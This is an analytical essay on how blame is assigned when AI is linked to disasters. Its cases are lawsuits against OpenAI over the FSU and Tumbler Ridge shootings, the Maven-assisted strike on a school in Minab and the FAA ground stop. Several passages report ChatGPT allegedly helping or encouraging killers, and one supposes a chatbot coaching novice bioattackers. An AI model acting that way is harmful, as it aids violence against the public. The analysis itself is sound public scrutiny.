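WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* reports that Ikner's lawyers asked the state in October for everything it had gathered about OpenAI, including anything that might help him on guilt or punishment. The law allows Florida to treat Ikner as the killer and OpenAI as an accomplice, but his lawyers could quote the attorney general's statements about OpenAI's role to argue against a death sentence.

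### Tumbler Ridge

Tumbler Ridge is a town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then five students and an education assistant at the secondary school, before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for conversations about gun violence. The victims' lawyers say that an internal safety team read the conversations and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders overruled it. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports OpenAI's explanation that the case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat and that it had to consider her privacy. The company closed the account, but she opened another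 and went on discussing violence. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack.

News of the closed account came out that same month. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a public letter for not alerting the police. Days later, several families sued the company in San Francisco for negligence; Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* counts six suits, and later reports count seven. In September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school also sued, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

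The two sides disagree about who made the decision in June. The plaintiffs say Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made it and that the company was protecting its reputation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in it, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports. Jurors might well forgive a careful misjudgement by safety staff more readily than a decision by an executive responsible for the company's image.

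#### Canada's official response

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the killer's interactions with ChatGPT. The company did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

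The privacy office investigating the massacre says it is examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately when it composed its replies, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour". This allows the office to use the one law it can enforce to address a question many people want answered, whether the chatbot encouraged the killer. OpenAI had given the killer's privacy as a reason for not calling the police.

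The province's premier, David Eby, was more direct in September, when he promised the plaintiffs the government's full support and blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November the province and the local school district had also sued OpenAI and Altman, in California. They want the company to pay for the emergency response and for a new school, since the old one never reopened. They also want it to change ChatGPT and hand over the killer's chat logs, which it had given only to the federal police.

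OpenAI wants the families' cases moved to Canada. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". OpenAI is arguing about which court should hear the case, but it is also listing other causes, including guns and schools, which were also blamed after Columbine.

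OpenAI adds that a Canadian court could more easily compel evidence. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports the province's reply, made in its own case, that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal reviews, is in the United States. OpenAI's argument is less persuasive because the company is also fighting an order in British Columbia to hand over documents. Still, a company can accept a court's authority while disputing a regulator's without contradicting itself.

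### How ChatGPT got into the headlines

| | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 17 April 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| When OpenAI first noticed the account, as far as it has said | After the attack | Eight months before the attack |
| When ChatGPT became a major part of the story | April 2026, almost a year later | The same month |
| What brought it there | Release of chat logs, then a prosecutor | Reports that the company had known and had not told the police |

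The company's prior knowledge made news much faster than anything the chatbot had written. It takes one sentence to explain that a company suspected someone and kept quiet, whereas the FSU logs would fill about ten books and somebody had to obtain them first. ChatGPT therefore made headlines sooner after the Tumbler Ridge shooting than after the one at FSU, even though the public knew less about what it had told the Tumbler Ridge killer. In November British Columbia was still trying to get those logs.

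Both stories began before the lawsuits, which amplified them. The lawsuits came within two weeks of each other in the spring of 2026, although the attacks were ten months apart. Tumbler Ridge may have led journalists and lawyers to look again at the older FSU case. Joshi connected her husband's death with others, saying that OpenAI "knew this would happen". But the timing could also be a coincidence, since the FSU logs may have become public when they did for reasons unrelated to Tumbler Ridge.

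It also helped that Florida's leaders were already campaigning against technology companies. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, lists three actions Uthmeier took in one week of autumn 2026, aimed at Meta, the messaging platform Discord and social media for minors. Stone expected causal stories to do well when people in prominent positions tell them, and an attorney general is especially well placed because he can issue subpoenas as well as hold press conferences.

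American law gives victims a further reason to sue someone other than the gun's maker or seller. In 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. According to Joshi's complaint, Ikner got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, and one was her former service weapon. For a lawyer who wants a defendant able to pay large damages, OpenAI is an easier target than the gun's manufacturer, regardless of which company contributed more to the deaths.

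Yet reporters still describe both events as shootings at a particular place, with ChatGPT as a suspect or a defendant. They write that an "FSU shooting survivor" has sued OpenAI, or that the company faces claims over the "Tumbler Ridge mass shooting". This naming fits experiments on blame, in which people favour a deliberate human act as the cause. The logs and the closed account have changed what people blame besides the shooter, a question that also arose after Columbine.

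### The legal argument

In court, that question becomes whether a company can be liable for murders someone else chose to commit. The plaintiffs make several arguments that it can, and OpenAI has a different response to each.

#### The gunman's own crime

A plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A deliberate crime by a third person can break this connection. Lawyers call such a crime an intervening act, and a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability.

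The rule has an exception. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, a careless defendant can still be liable for harm from someone else's crime if they should have realised that somebody might take the opportunity to commit it, or if the risk of such a crime is what made their conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries can't escape liability by saying that the burglar acted freely.

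OpenAI relies on the rule. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company has asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The plaintiffs rely on the exception, so they must show that OpenAI should have foreseen the crime.

#### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

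In the Florida cases, OpenAI says it could not have known what the shooter planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi's lawyers answer that the conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking human".

Hindsight makes their argument look stronger than it is, because a lawyer can pick the alarming messages out of 6,600 after the shooting has happened. Prediction is harder still because so few users become killers. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them will go on to commit a massacre. An automated filter flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everybody else. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

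This defence is much weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where people had already read what the filter had flagged. If the complaints are right, trained staff judged this particular user dangerous enough to report. They did not know when or where she might act, and eight months passed before the shooting, but the law does not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the details.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI already knew in June 2025 that the FSU suspect had used ChatGPT. OpenAI also knew that a man had used ChatGPT in planning a bombing in Las Vegas that January. These cases made it foreseeable that some user would kill, but not which one. Nothing public establishes that the people who decided what to do about Van Rootselaar's account had the earlier cases in mind.

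#### A duty to warn

Foreseeing a crime does not by itself create a legal duty to prevent it. A bystander who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, generally has no duty to report it. American courts make exceptions for certain relationships, and the best known comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university clinic had told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

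The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want something similar for chatbots. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI told the California court that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). There are good reasons to agree. A therapist is trained and sees a few dozen patients in person, while a chatbot company has vast numbers of users and has met none of them. California has since limited the therapist's duty to threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and a user who talks about gun violence in general may not have named any.

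The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI had taken on part of the task. It ran a system to find dangerous users, employed people to review what the system found, and had rules on when to call the police. Courts sometimes hold that a party that volunteers to protect others must do so with reasonable care. Unfortunately, applying that rule here would make a company that never looked at its users' conversations safer from lawsuits than one that looked and made a mistake.

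Privacy is a poor excuse for not reporting. The terms that applied to Canadian users in June 2025 allowed OpenAI to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. They did not require it to do so, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it had no duty to report.

Even if there were a duty to warn, the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning would have helped. The police in *Tarasoff* were warned about the man and released him. In Tumbler Ridge, a warning would have given the police eight months to visit the house or remove the guns, but nobody can say with confidence what they would have done. OpenAI's references to local police and firearms regulation are a reasonable start on the argument that a warning might not have helped.

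The theory has to be different for FSU, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the attack. Joshi's lawyers argue that the company should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate, according to PBS. That would make the missing warning a design flaw.

#### Aiding and abetting

British Columbia accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to AP's *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, Uthmeier's prosecutors looked into whether ChatGPT had "aided, abetted or advised" a crime. These are the most serious accusations. They are also the hardest to prove, because an accomplice normally has to know about the wrong and help anyway. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors usually have to show that the accomplice wanted the crime to succeed.

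The Supreme Court interpreted civil liability for aiding an attack strictly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under a federal terrorism law. The family of a man murdered in an attack in Istanbul argued that social media companies had aided it by hosting the Islamic State's posts and recommending them to users. The justices unanimously rejected this argument because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

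Unlike a social media feed, ChatGPT wrote replies to one person's own questions. This makes its help easier to call substantial, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew of the danger. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff knew of the danger in June 2025 and closed the killer's account then. She later used ChatGPT through a second account, which the company says nobody there knew about. If so, OpenAI never knowingly served her after it learned of the danger.

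The plaintiffs could close this gap by arguing that anything the chatbot could infer from the conversation counts as the company's knowledge. Uthmeier's remark about murder charges depends on the same idea. But ChatGPT isn't a person, and prosecutors normally prove a company's guilt through what its employees did and knew. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that the attorney general was considering charges against the corporation and had sent subpoenas about how it trains its model to deal with threats of harm. The subpoenas are a sensible place to start because they concern decisions that people made.

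#### A defective product

Product liability avoids the problem of knowledge, because the maker of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if nobody at the company was careless. OpenAI's first answer is that ChatGPT isn't a product.

The classification matters because the First Amendment protects expression but not the sale of defective products. In 2025 a federal judge in another part of Florida considered the issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a George Mason University (2026) presentation on chatbot liability discusses. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using a chatbot made to play characters. The judge let the claim proceed where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling does not bind the judge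 in the FSU cases, but lawyers on both sides have probably studied it. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defense in the FSU litigation, and *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports a widow's reply that the defense does not protect the company.

The plaintiffs then have to say what the defect was. Joshi's lawyers say that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never designed it to. British Columbia criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. According to the province, the guidelines told ChatGPT to assume the best about users without asking what they intended, and OpenAI added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025. But the guidelines do require ChatGPT to refuse when a user signals illegal intent, and OpenAI says in the document that its released models do not fully follow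 it. A lawyer would still need to show that the instruction to assume the best affected the answers the killer received.

The plaintiffs' strongest theory appears to be negligence in handling the flagged account for Tumbler Ridge, and defective design for FSU. Both concern something OpenAI did or failed to build. The accusation that OpenAI was an accomplice attracts more attention but is less well supported.

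### Information that anyone could find

When Joshi sued, OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has used this defence in the Florida cases ever since.

This is a claim about counterfactual contribution. If a short search would have turned up the facts, Ikner would have found them without ChatGPT, and the two men would still be dead. OpenAI is probably right about the facts ChatGPT gave him. Gunmen carried out mass shootings for decades before chatbots existed, and Ikner had access to guns at home. The GAO likewise judged that chatbots had given its investigators familiar details, only faster.

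Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, rejects the comparison with a search engine. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," he said when he filed the September suits. He means that ChatGPT gives advice as well as facts. It can take earlier messages into account, so a question that would be innocent from a stranger may not be from somebody who has talked about massacres for months.

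OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning. While describing improvements to its safeguards in an April 2026 blog post, it wrote that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. A plaintiff could quote that sentence to a jury. If the pattern reveals the danger, pointing out that each reply contained only public facts is a weak defense.

The defence that the information was public is also irrelevant to whether OpenAI should have called the Canadian police, because its leaders were deciding what to do about a person they had been told was dangerous. The defence is fairly good against the claim that ChatGPT taught a killer something, but weaker against the claim that it encouraged him.

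### Bomb recipes after Oklahoma City

The argument over public information is older than chatbots. On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, killing 168 people. Within weeks, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on bomb-making instructions on the internet, which was then new to most Americans. Little suggested that McVeigh had learned to make his bomb online, and printed manuals had been on sale for decades. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on spreading such instructions, and the Senate adopted a version of it that June.

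Civil liberties groups objected that the same facts were in library books, and OpenAI now makes a similar argument. The terrorism law that Congress passed in 1996 dropped the ban and asked the Justice Department for a study. The department reported in 1997 that instructions were easy to find in print and online, and that the Constitution would allow a narrow ban aimed at people who spread them for criminal purposes. Congress passed such a ban in August 1999, four months after Columbine, whose killers had also brought home-made bombs. It is now a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one.

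In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a civil case of the same period, a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The case established that instructions are not always protected speech. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals. Few publishers would concede that, and OpenAI has not.

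In both episodes, legislators and judges asked what the person providing the information knew or intended. They did not excuse everyone whose information was already public, but they also did not hold people responsible merely for publishing facts. An author of a web page in 1995 had no idea who was reading it, so the test was easy to apply and almost always favoured the author. A chatbot, however, may have received a year of messages from the reader. If the FSU and Tumbler Ridge courts followed the old test, they would have to decide whether those messages amount to knowledge, and whose knowledge it is.

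The campaign also suggests that news coverage linking a new technology to a disaster may not lead to lasting blame or quick legislation. The internet's possible role in the bombing drew excited attention in May 1995, but people remember the event by the city and the bomber. The narrow law passed four years later, after a second massacre.

### With thousands of dead

The shootings killed two people at Florida State University and eight at Tumbler Ridge. The nearest evidence of how people would assign blame for a much larger attack is 11 September 2001, when hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. Airlines had let them board with knives, and American flight schools had taught some of them to fly. People don't call it an aviation or flight-school disaster, and al-Qaeda has remained the named cause. This suggests that the more people a deliberate killer kills, the less likely a helper is to replace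 the killer as the named cause.

But the number of dead did draw more attention to everyone who had contributed. In November 2001 Congress required the government to check foreigners who wanted to learn to fly large aircraft. Two years later, although the hijackers had acted deliberately, a federal judge refused to dismiss negligence claims against the airlines and Boeing, ruling that it was foreseeable that hijackers might crash a plane.

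The attackers in the hypothetical epidemic also need more help than a gunman does. Almost anybody with a gun can kill people in a crowd, so a chatbot's contribution to a shooting is likely to be small and hard to prove. Four people with little laboratory experience would fail repeatedly, and they may not be able to work out why from published facts. If the chatbot explained the failures to them, its developer could not easily use OpenAI's defence in Florida. Unlike the hijackers, the four attackers also have no organisation behind them for a government to pursue, so once the police had arrested them, the developer would be the largest remaining target.

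Lawsuits might be a less reliable way of finding out what the chatbot did. Eleven days after the September 11 hijackings, a new law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a public fund for the victims. About 97% of the bereaved families took money from the fund and gave up their right to sue the airlines. If Congress protected an AI company in the same way after an epidemic, few families would be left to demand the chat logs in court.

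## When a state or an operator is answerable: the Minab strike and the US ground stop

The shooters at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge meant to kill, but in many disasters nobody intends harm, and people hold the government or company in charge answerable instead. On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and on 13 November a fault in a communications network stopped flights across the United States. In both cases people soon suspected an AI system, and others replied that AI was not the cause. That seems to be true of the flights but only partly true of the school.

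### How officials avoid blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* (2011) that people blame an official when they believe that somebody suffered an avoidable harm and that the official was responsible for it. Officials can try to weaken either belief, and Hood sorts these attempts into three strategies.

The presentational strategy is to play down the harm, offer an excuse, change the subject or say nothing until reporters lose interest. The agency strategy is to make somebody else responsible, for example by hiring a contractor. The policy strategy is to choose whatever course is easiest to defend. For example, a hospital may require doctors to follow a written protocol, because it is hard to fault a doctor who followed it even if the patient dies.

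Officials can argue about blame after a disaster, but they usually have to allocate responsibility and choose policies before one. A contract that makes the customer answerable for the data, or a rule that a person must approve every strike, may settle who is at fault years in advance. Hood thought some blame avoidance could benefit the public, because a clear division of responsibility helps people find the right official and fear of blame can make officials careful.

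In a 2009 article on "crisis exploitation", Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe the politics after a crisis as a series of framing contests between officials and critics. The two sides dispute how severe the event was, and whether it was bad luck or a sign that something is badly wrong. They dispute the cause, with governments tending to point to outside forces and critics to failures at home. They also dispute who is responsible, which affects whether anyone has to resign.

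The article draws on 15 crises. In August 2002 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was behind in the polls when the Elbe flooded. He took charge of the response and narrowly won re-election the next month. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people three days before a general election. Spain's government insisted that Basque separatists were responsible while the police were finding evidence against jihadists, and the governing party lost the election. Boin and colleagues suggest that leaders' fates depend partly on how long they have been in office, how the press already regards them and who runs the official inquiry. The cases are few and varied, so these are hypotheses more than findings. Madrid illustrates the risk of naming a cause early, because contrary evidence may come out while the public is still paying attention.

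Neither theory deals with machines, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone does. It describes how a human operator who takes the blame can protect an automated system and its makers. She named it after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them when the speed readings failed.

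The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona also fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An operator in a moral crumple zone may still be at fault, and prosecutors said this one had been streaming a television show. But an inquiry limited to the operator will miss whoever designed a job in which a person watches a machine for hours and then has seconds to react.

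### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and still stood next to it. Teachers had been calling parents to pick up their children because bombs were falling on Tehran.

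Reported death tolls differ. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, published in March, attributes a toll of at least 175 to Iranian state media, but AP (2026) gives the state media figure as 168. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) counts more than 150 dead, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, told AP that it had identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at no more than 168. The Airwars figure is the best supported because the group identified victims by name.

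#### Why people suspected AI

Albergotti (2026) recalls in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI became a leading suspected cause within days. Journalists had recently reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon was also in a public dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask about the use of AI in the war.

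They had some grounds for asking, because the military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Claude is one of the models inside it. The Washington Post reported on 11 March that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that the school was on an American target list. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against concluding that Maven had picked the school, saying he would be surprised if the site had not been on a list already.

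In its lawsuit against the government for labelling it a supply chain risk, Anthropic cited press reports that the military had attacked Iran with the company's tools within hours of acting against it. In court, the reports suggested that the Pentagon trusted Claude, but they also publicly connected Claude with a campaign in which a school had been hit.

#### The data that people kept

Another explanation appeared on the same day as the Washington Post's report. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes officials who told The New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". They called it human error in wartime.

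The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an office responsible for keeping its entry current. The entry for the Minab site still described a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that the school had been walled off years earlier. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

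A week later Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reported that the people who compile such lists were to blame and that AI would probably not have made the mistake. An internet search could have found the school. He is probably right that software could have caught the error, but that doesn't establish what Maven did with the faulty entry.

#### What investigators are said to have found

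In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation answered part of that question in anonymous interviews for the Los Angeles Times article. They described an accumulation of small failures. The site's outdated classification went into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output included the site among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare such lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven had cut much of that work to minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

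Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated information. The officials did not know why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting errors in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. But after the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that the staff's expectation was not absurd, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

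Hegseth had also removed a check by making cuts of about 90% to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

There is little reason to think that Maven or Claude mistook a school for a base, since the mistake was in the data before the software received it. There is better evidence that people relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Maven may also have contributed to the strike by making a larger and faster campaign feasible.

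Speed could matter even if the software made no mistakes. As an invented example, suppose one in every 200 sites on a target list has become a school or a clinic, and careful reviewers catch nine out of ten of them. A campaign of 100 strikes would hit 0.05 such sites on average, and a campaign of 1,000 would hit 0.5. If the larger campaign rushed its reviewers and they caught only half, it would hit 2.5, 50 times as many as the small, careful campaign. Nobody has established how many targets the military could have prepared without Maven, and people gave the order for a massive assault.

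These findings spread widely in versions that gave AI more prominence. The officials' account begins with outdated intelligence, but the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* put AI first. Both rely on the same Bloomberg interviews, so they add no independent evidence that AI was the main cause.

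#### "A human makes the final decision"

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would always decide what to shoot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). But he thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision, and so had not broken Anthropic's policies.

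The Next Web finds these statements hard to reconcile, because anyone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether the principle was followed. This objection is a little too strong, since American procedure requires people to review and approve a target, and Amodei could reasonably assume that somebody had done so. But he could not know whether that person had the time and information to question the software's output.

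In Hood's terms, Anthropic's rule that a human must always decide is a policy strategy that also allocates responsibility, because it means a human is always at fault, whatever the model contributed. Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of shifting blame to "an unnamed 'human'". The rule also has a good purpose, since people who know the decision is theirs have a reason to check. It works badly when they approve so many targets that checking becomes a formality.

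The operators Elish describes are usually named, like the pilots of flight 447, but the person who made the final decision at Minab is still not publicly known. Blame passed to the "thousands of people" who, in Albergotti's description, gather intelligence and build target lists, so no particular person has to explain the strike.

The answer is simpler under international law, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever tools they use. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They did not need to decide how much software had contributed to that failure. The White House dismissed the report, and a spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

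#### What the Pentagon has not released

President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have fired the missile, although Iran has no Tomahawks. In late June he said there had been missiles "flying all over the place" and that he did not think it was the United States. By then, according to AP, the military had long known that it had carried out strikes in the area. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details within a month.

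The investigation into the Minab strike began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the findings until after the congressional elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, so the bill would have no effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on.

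The public does not know who approved the target, how long anyone spent on it, what Maven displayed about the site, or whether Claude processed anything related to it. These facts would settle what part AI played in the strike. The military holds nearly all the evidence, whereas in the epidemic and the shootings the developer holds the chat records. Anthropic says it cannot see how its model was used.

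In November a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. He connected the school strike with Hegseth's removal of rules meant to protect civilians, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* (roughly, "Americans' confession to the massacre of the children of Minab"). Myers (2026), in *Hegseth denounces impeachment charges in rare press briefing*, reported that Hegseth called his potential removal an attack on his "success". Mehr, which has an obvious interest in the story, describes blind trust in AI as part of the American crime, so for this audience the AI system's involvement makes the state look worse.

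### The ground stop of 13 November

The American air traffic failure was far less deadly and far easier to investigate. From about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures nationwide at 3.54 p.m. and let them resume at 8.15 p.m.

#### Suspicion and denial

People suspected a cyberattack, as they had after the previous nationwide stop in January 2023, which the FAA traced to contract workers who had accidentally deleted files. People also suspected SMART, the FAA's newly extended AI traffic-management tool. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection on social media while aircraft were still on the ground.

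That evening the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, held a briefing at the White House. Mullin said investigators had seen no evidence of a cyberattack or AI interference but were still looking. In *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Ryan (2026) quotes Duffy as saying there was "no possible way" that SMART could have affected what happened, because it gives controllers recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process controllers' radar data.

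Yet *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) notes that Duffy had no ready answer when reporters asked why the network had overloaded on an ordinary day. This does not contradict his argument, even if it looks suspicious, because an engineer can rule out a device that is not connected to the failed system before knowing what broke. But the argument had a gap. The failure was in the telecommunications network, and a tool with no link to STARS or ERAM might in principle send data over that network. Later evidence closed the gap by identifying the equipment that had sent the excess traffic.

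#### The router, the technician and the contractor

Within two days the FAA had traced the overload to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The contractor, L3Harris, had installed new routers at both while replacing old copper lines. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said investigators had not yet established whether the device, its installation or its configuration was at fault.

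On 1 December Bedford told a House committee that two of the three were to blame. Technicians had tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, a fault in the fibre line still kept it from working properly. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying that a technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages.

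L3Harris had issued a different account the day before, blaming an incompatibility between two types of router and asking the manufacturer to change the software, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, had already said of its routers, "They did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). A union of FAA technicians pointed out that its members had not done the work.

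The technician may be an example of Elish's crumple zone. He was the person nearest to the failure, and "forced it through" suggests recklessness. But one man at a remote site should not be able to disrupt 17 control centres, and Bedford said he was surprised the effects had spread so far. Senators focused on the system around him. Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused a failure when 68 earlier ones had not, and Tammy Duckworth said the FAA should supervise its contractors at every step.

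Duffy told the senators on 2 December that it was "our vendor's error" (AVweb, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*). He also admitted that nobody had monitored the network adequately and that his department's oversight had fallen short. The department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). Duffy said the company had not handed over its logs from the outage, which L3Harris disputes. The cause is fairly clear, but fault is still disputed.

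#### The request for money

Duffy asked for $50 billion on the evening of the ground stop, before anybody could explain the overload. He had previously wanted $30 billion, on top of the $12.5 billion Congress provided in 2025. This is crisis exploitation in Boin and colleagues' sense. "Exploitation" need not imply dishonesty here, because the network is old and a failure is a natural time to ask for a new one.

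The request was, however, in tension with the rest of Duffy's account. The more the outage was due to a contractor's mistake that 68 other installations had avoided, the less it was due to the old network, and the weaker the case for spending $50 billion. Bedford called the router work routine replacement and separated it from the modernisation programme. Otherwise, critics could have said that modernising the network had brought it down.

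The two men's departments also described the severity differently. The FAA stressed that some radar and radio had kept working and that the stop had not caused every cancellation that day. Duffy told senators "our network, is breaking" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*). Both descriptions can be true, but only Duffy's supports a request for more money.

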